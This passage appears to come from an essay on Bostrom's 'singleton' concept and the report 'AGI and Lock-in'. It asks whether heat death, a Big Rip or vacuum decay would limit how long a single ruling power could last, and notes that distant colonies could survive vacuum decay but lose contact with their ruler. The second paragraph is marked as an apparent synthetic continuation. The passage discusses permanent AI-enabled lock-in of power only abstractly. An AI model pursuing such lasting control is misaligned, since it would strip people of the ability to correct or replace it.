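If an event such as heat death or a Big Rip is certain to happen, no singleton can last forever, and none can exist on the most literal reading of Bostrom's definition. But his definition is more useful if it covers only threats that some agent could prevent. Heat death is too remote to matter to a ruler hoping to last a million or even a trillion years, and *AGI and Lock-in* notes that standard cosmology doesn't predict a Big Rip.

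Vacuum decay is different because it could in principle happen at any time. The fact that it hasn't happened here is only weak evidence that it is rare, since nobody would be left to notice if it had. If space keeps expanding as cosmologists expect, the destruction could never reach galaxies that were already far enough away. Colonies there would survive, but they could not communicate with the ruler who sent them.
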